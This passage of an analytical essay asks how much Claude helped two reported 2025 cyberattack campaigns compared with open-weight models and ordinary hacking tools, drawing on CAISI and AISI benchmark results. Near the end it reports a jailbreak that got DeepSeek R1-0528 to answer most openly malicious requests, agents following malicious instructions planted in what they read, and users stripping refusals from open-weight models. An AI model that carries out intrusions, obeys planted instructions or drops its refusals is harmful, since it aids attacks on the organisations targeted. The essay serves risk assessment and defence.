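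The largest advantage of a test harness is that failed attempts have no consequences. Anthropic acknowledged in its card that real systems "resist repeated intrusion attempts", but said web flaws leave more room for failure because an attacker can practise on a local copy. The 30-try rule suits such practice but allows far too many attempts for guessing passwords on a monitored network.

The company that runs a commercial model can also detect attackers who use it. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered its detection. Attacking 30 organisations improved the group's chances of getting into at least one, but that much activity also helped to expose it. No benchmark simulates this risk by closing the model's account partway through a test.

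## Whether open-weight models or ordinary hacking tools would have sufficed

Anthropic could close the espionage group's accounts because the group used Claude on Anthropic's systems. An attacker who runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on their own machines has no account for a company to close, and one who relies on scanners and scripts doesn't need a language model. If either substitute would have been enough in 2025, the two campaigns are evidence that Claude was convenient, but not that it gave attackers a new ability.

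### What ordinary tools already did

The espionage group's toolkit supports the sceptics. Anthropic reported that the group used network scanners, password crackers, and programs for attacking databases and analysing compiled code, all standard among security testers. According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, several researchers thought that AI agents did not automate attacks much better than decades-old hacking tools.

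The objection is stronger for some parts of an intrusion than for others.

| Part of the attack | What ordinary tools could do | What still needed a person or a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | List machines, services and software versions | Work out what an unfamiliar system was for |
| Passwords | Try long lists and crack scrambled passwords | Decide which accounts were worth using |
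| Known flaws | Run ready-made exploits | Adapt an exploit that did not fit |
| Stolen data | Search for fixed patterns, such as card numbers | Judge which documents mattered, and to whom |
| Extortion | Fill in a standard letter | Read the victim's accounts and write a demand to match |

Scripts do repetitive work well because a programmer can foresee every case, which is harder with an unfamiliar network. A scanner could have listed the services on the network of one of the espionage group's victims, but someone had to recognise which were worth attacking. The attacker who broke into hundreds of firewalls in early 2026 used AI and still got stuck when a network differed from the plan. Anthropic's September 2026 claim that an unusual setup no longer protects its owner, because AI has made varied and obscure systems easy to understand, is therefore too strong.

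In the Carnegie Mellon simulations, a model chose the attack actions and ordinary programs carried them out. A simple rule, such as trying every known exploit on every machine, might also have done well, because the researchers had planted a route to every target. On a monitored network, the same rule would probably have set off far more alarms.

The fair comparison is with people using ordinary tools, not with the tools alone. Anthropic's estimate that the espionage work would have taken about ten people implies that such a team could have done it without Claude, and a state intelligence service can hire ten people. The extortionist apparently worked alone, and without Claude would probably have had to attack fewer organisations or send cruder demands.

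Suppose a skilled person with ordinary tools needs 40 hours of attention for each organisation (an invented figure). An agent could save some of that time.

| | Starting scans and password attempts | Reading results and writing code | Sorting stolen data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 4 hours | 20 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| Fully automatic scanning | 0 | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| An agent that leaves a tenth of the reading and sorting | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

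Better scanning lets one person attack about 1.1 times as many organisations, while the agent lets them attack 5.3 times as many. The agent's advantage depends on reading and sorting taking up most of the person's time, and it would disappear if checking the agent's false claims took them just as long. Anthropic published no comparison between Claude and a scripted version of the same attack. Tiffany Saade of Cisco told CyberScoop that Claude clearly offered speed and scale, but asked whether that was enough to make hackers prefer language models to other kinds of automation.

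Attackers also use AI to write ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 attackers were copying text from chatbots to build malware and fraudulent emails, and that after the release of Claude Code they used it to write scripts faster. A scanner written by a model is an ordinary tool if it runs without the model, so closing the attacker's account stops further help but doesn't take away the scanner.

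### What open-weight models could do in mid-2025

Open-weight models are closer substitutes for Claude than ordinary hacking tools because they can read, write and run tools. In the best published comparison, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested seven models on Cybench and on CVE-Bench, which is built on publicly catalogued flaws in web applications.

| Model | Released | Files public | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
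|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | No | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | Yes | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Yes | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | Yes | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Yes | 50.5% | 40.0% |

On Cybench, gpt-oss matched Opus 4, since the difference between them is about one puzzle in 40. On CVE-Bench it solved only about two-thirds as much. CVE-Bench is probably the better guide to the campaigns, because intruders attack real software and have little use for puzzles about flawed encryption schemes. (In a separate check, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 got a Cybench answer from the internet and none for Opus 4. Three cases are too few to explain GPT-5's lead.)

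The two attackers had different substitutes available. By mid-September the espionage group could have downloaded gpt-oss or DeepSeek V3.1. Anthropic found the extortion activity in June, when the strongest open-weight model in the table was R1-0528, which was only a few weeks old and solved about half as much of CVE-Bench as Opus 4.

An attacker can also retrain an open-weight model, which might close the gap. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model on hacking puzzles in an environment where it could write and run code (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, released in April 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even this version did not reach "High" cyber capability, the level at which the company's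 policy calls for stronger safeguards.

Few criminals could match OpenAI's training methods, so the experiment is good evidence that retraining would not have turned gpt-oss into a leading hacking model. It is weaker evidence that gpt-oss was useless to attackers, because neither campaign seems to have needed expert-level hacking, and training on puzzles does not test whether a model can sort stolen files. The NYU ransomware prototype had already shown that open-weight models could do this and write the ransom note.

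Open-weight models were further behind on multi-step tasks they had to complete on their own. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that R1 did slightly better on such tasks than o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024. On separate AI research tasks, R1 did about as well as the older GPT-4o and worse than every other leading model. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists a further test of DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025. According to METR's summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, DeepSeek's mid-2025 models performed about as well on their own as the leading models of late 2024.

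### How far behind they were

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from three months to ten, partly because they are based on different measures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one index. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. For models released since January 2026, it put the lag at four months.

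Epoch's index covers general ability and is a poor guide to hacking. It puts the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 slightly ahead of Opus 4, at 139.6 to 138.3, but R1-0528 scored 31 points lower than Opus 4 on CVE-Bench and 11 points lower on Cybench in CAISI's hacking tests. CAISI reported in September 2025 that the gap between American and DeepSeek models was largest in software engineering and hacking, the two skills the espionage group relied on most.

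AISI found that, on hacking tasks alone, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months. In July 2026 it estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The espionage group was active in September 2025, and counting back 6 to 10 months gives November 2024 to March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in that period, so the best open-weight model available to the group was probably about as good at hacking as it was.

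How much the attackers would have lost by switching to an open-weight model depends on which Claude model they used, which is unknown. If the espionage group used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic still offered, an open-weight model might have done nearly as well. If it used Opus 4.1, an open-weight model would have been about half a year behind. The extortionist would have had weaker substitutes, since the same lag put open-weight models in June at about the level of the best models from December 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed.

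The best models were improving faster in 2026, so the shorter lag does not mean that open-weight models had come closer in ability. If the length of task that the best models can finish doubles every *d* months, a model that trails by *L* months can finish tasks 2^(−*L*/*d*) times as long as the best models can. The table applies this formula to AISI's lags and its two estimates of the doubling time.

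| AISI's lag | Doubling time | Task length the open-weight model can finish, as a share of the best model's |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 months (models of 2025) | 8 months | 59% to 42% |
| 4 to 7 months (July 2026) | 4.7 months | 55% to 36% |

The calculation is rough because AISI did not measure the lag in task lengths. But it suggests that the difference in ability stayed about the same while the lag shrank.

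Developers' own figures tend to make the gap look smaller. DeepSeek reported that V4 performed about as well as the leading American models, but CAISI found that it trailed them on tests DeepSeek had not reported, including one of hacking puzzles. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private.

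### Why the lag does not settle the question

#### Coding agents

Evaluators usually give every model similar software, but attackers choose a model and its software together. Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models, so an open-weight model needed another coding agent, perhaps one that suited it less well. AISI said it had not adapted its setup to the open-weight models, so it probably slightly underestimated them.

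The espionage group could have switched to another model more easily than the extortionist. It had already written an attack framework and linked Claude to its tools through an open standard protocol, so much of that programming would have worked with a different model. The extortionist seems to have relied on a largely unmodified Claude Code.

#### Running costs

Open-weight models are free to download, but running them takes powerful chips. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented Nvidia data-centre chips, which a state-backed group could easily afford to rent. In 2025, open-weight models were not clearly cheaper to use than closed ones. CAISI found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best across 13 tests and cost 35 percent less on average.

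By July 2026 the prices of running the models had diverged. AISI estimated that one run of "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek 71 times for the price of one Claude run, but the extra runs would not help if the model could never get past one of the steps.

Those are the prices the developers advertise for their own online services, where they can see users' requests. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring has to pay for private hardware, which may cost more.

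#### Long tasks

Models that do equally well on short tasks can differ a great deal on long ones. On AISI's short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In "The Last Ones", a longer simulation, it did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was weaker and seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. Anthropic's example of a break-in by the espionage group lists 14 steps for Claude. A model that completes each step 95 percent of the time would complete all 14 without help 49 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it would do so 23 percent of the time. If a person fixes each failed step, as the group's operators could, the better model needs help 0.7 times per attack on average (14 × 0.05) and the weaker one 1.4 times. A weaker model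 would then take up more of the operators' time without necessarily stopping the attack.

A benchmark that forbids human help exaggerates the practical difference between two models for a group that supervises its agents. It is a better guide for an attacker who wants to leave an agent unattended overnight.

#### Refusals and hijacking

Open-weight models also had an advantage for attackers that benchmark scores don't measure. When CAISI tested models with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The attackers would have had little need for a cover story with DeepSeek.

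Agents running on the same model were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. An intruder's agent reads files and web pages that the victim controls, so a defender could plant text there to mislead it. CAISI tested agents doing office tasks, though, not agents breaking into networks.

### What the choice of Claude shows

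Both attackers used Claude even though Anthropic could monitor them, refuse their requests and close their accounts, and open-weight models were free to download. This suggests that they thought Claude worked better. Testimony from Anthropic's Logan Graham that the group chose Claude for its coding ability fits this, but Anthropic benefits from that explanation.

The attackers' choice of Claude is weak evidence that it was better than open-weight models, because they could have had other reasons for choosing it. Claude Code was ready to use, and the operators may already have known it from ordinary programming work. They also hid their location and spread their work over many accounts, so they may have thought the risk of being caught was small. Suppose a group would choose Claude 80 percent of the time if it were clearly better, and 50 percent of the time if an open-weight model were just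 as good. If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, the choice of Claude would raise the probability that it was better from 50 percent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 percent.

The choice of Claude is even less informative about attackers in general because every campaign that Anthropic discovers on its own systems involves Claude, whatever most attackers prefer. Hackers who ran an open-weight model on their own machines in 2025 would not appear in any company's report. The Russian group behind the LameHug malware did use an open-weight model that summer, but through an online service and for a much simpler job.

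Saade's view that Chinese state hackers would have built something in-house assumes they had a private model good enough for the work. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. A secret government model might have been better than the published ones, but there is no public evidence that one existed.

Attackers' behaviour in 2026 is slightly better evidence. Anthropic described a criminal market in stolen access to commercial AI models, with brokers who sell login keys and resellers who use up one key after another. Stolen keys would appeal to attackers even if the models were no better than free ones, because the attackers could work at someone else's expense and under someone else's name. But one Russian-speaking criminal who already had working keys from several AI providers tried more than a dozen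 ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all without success. The criminal had little need for more free computing and presumably wanted a more capable model.

### What this means for uplift

Anthropic's September 2026 report measures uplift in speed, scale and depth relative to an attacker with no AI. But an attacker who loses access to Claude can switch to another model, so the harm Claude added is the difference between what the attacker did with it and what they would have done with the next best option.

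Claude mainly gave the espionage group speed and scale, since a state could have assembled a team of people to use the same ordinary tools. The extortionist probably gained more, because one person can't easily read the accounts of 17 organisations. Even so, ordinary extortion gangs had been stealing files and demanding six-figure sums for years.

Claude's contribution to the extortion case looks smaller when compared with what an open-weight model could have done. Such a model could have sorted the files and written the demands, and the criminal directed the break-ins, some of which may have started with passwords the criminal already had. An open-weight model would probably have made more mistakes during the intrusions, but someone looking for any weak organisation can abandon a difficult one.

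Claude's advantage over open-weight models is more likely to have mattered in the espionage case. Claude worked for hours between approvals, and open-weight models in 2025 were furthest behind on long, unsupervised tasks. With an open-weight model, the group might have needed more operators or reached fewer organisations. Whether it would still have broken into four organisations depends on how hard they were to breach, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

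By mid-2026 the espionage group would have had a good open-weight substitute. GLM-5.2, released that June, got about as far through AISI's simulated networks as Opus 4.5, which was probably stronger than anything the attackers had used. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit. Users who run the model themselves can also remove its refusals.

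Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better the following month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it averaged 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a test of writing exploits for the software inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had a way in.

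Neither campaign seems to have depended on the browser exploits that Kimi K3 could not write. An attacker who repeated the espionage campaign with a model like Kimi K3 on private hardware would still have to build or download the surrounding software and find people to supervise it. No AI company would see the requests, so the victims' defences would have to detect the attack.
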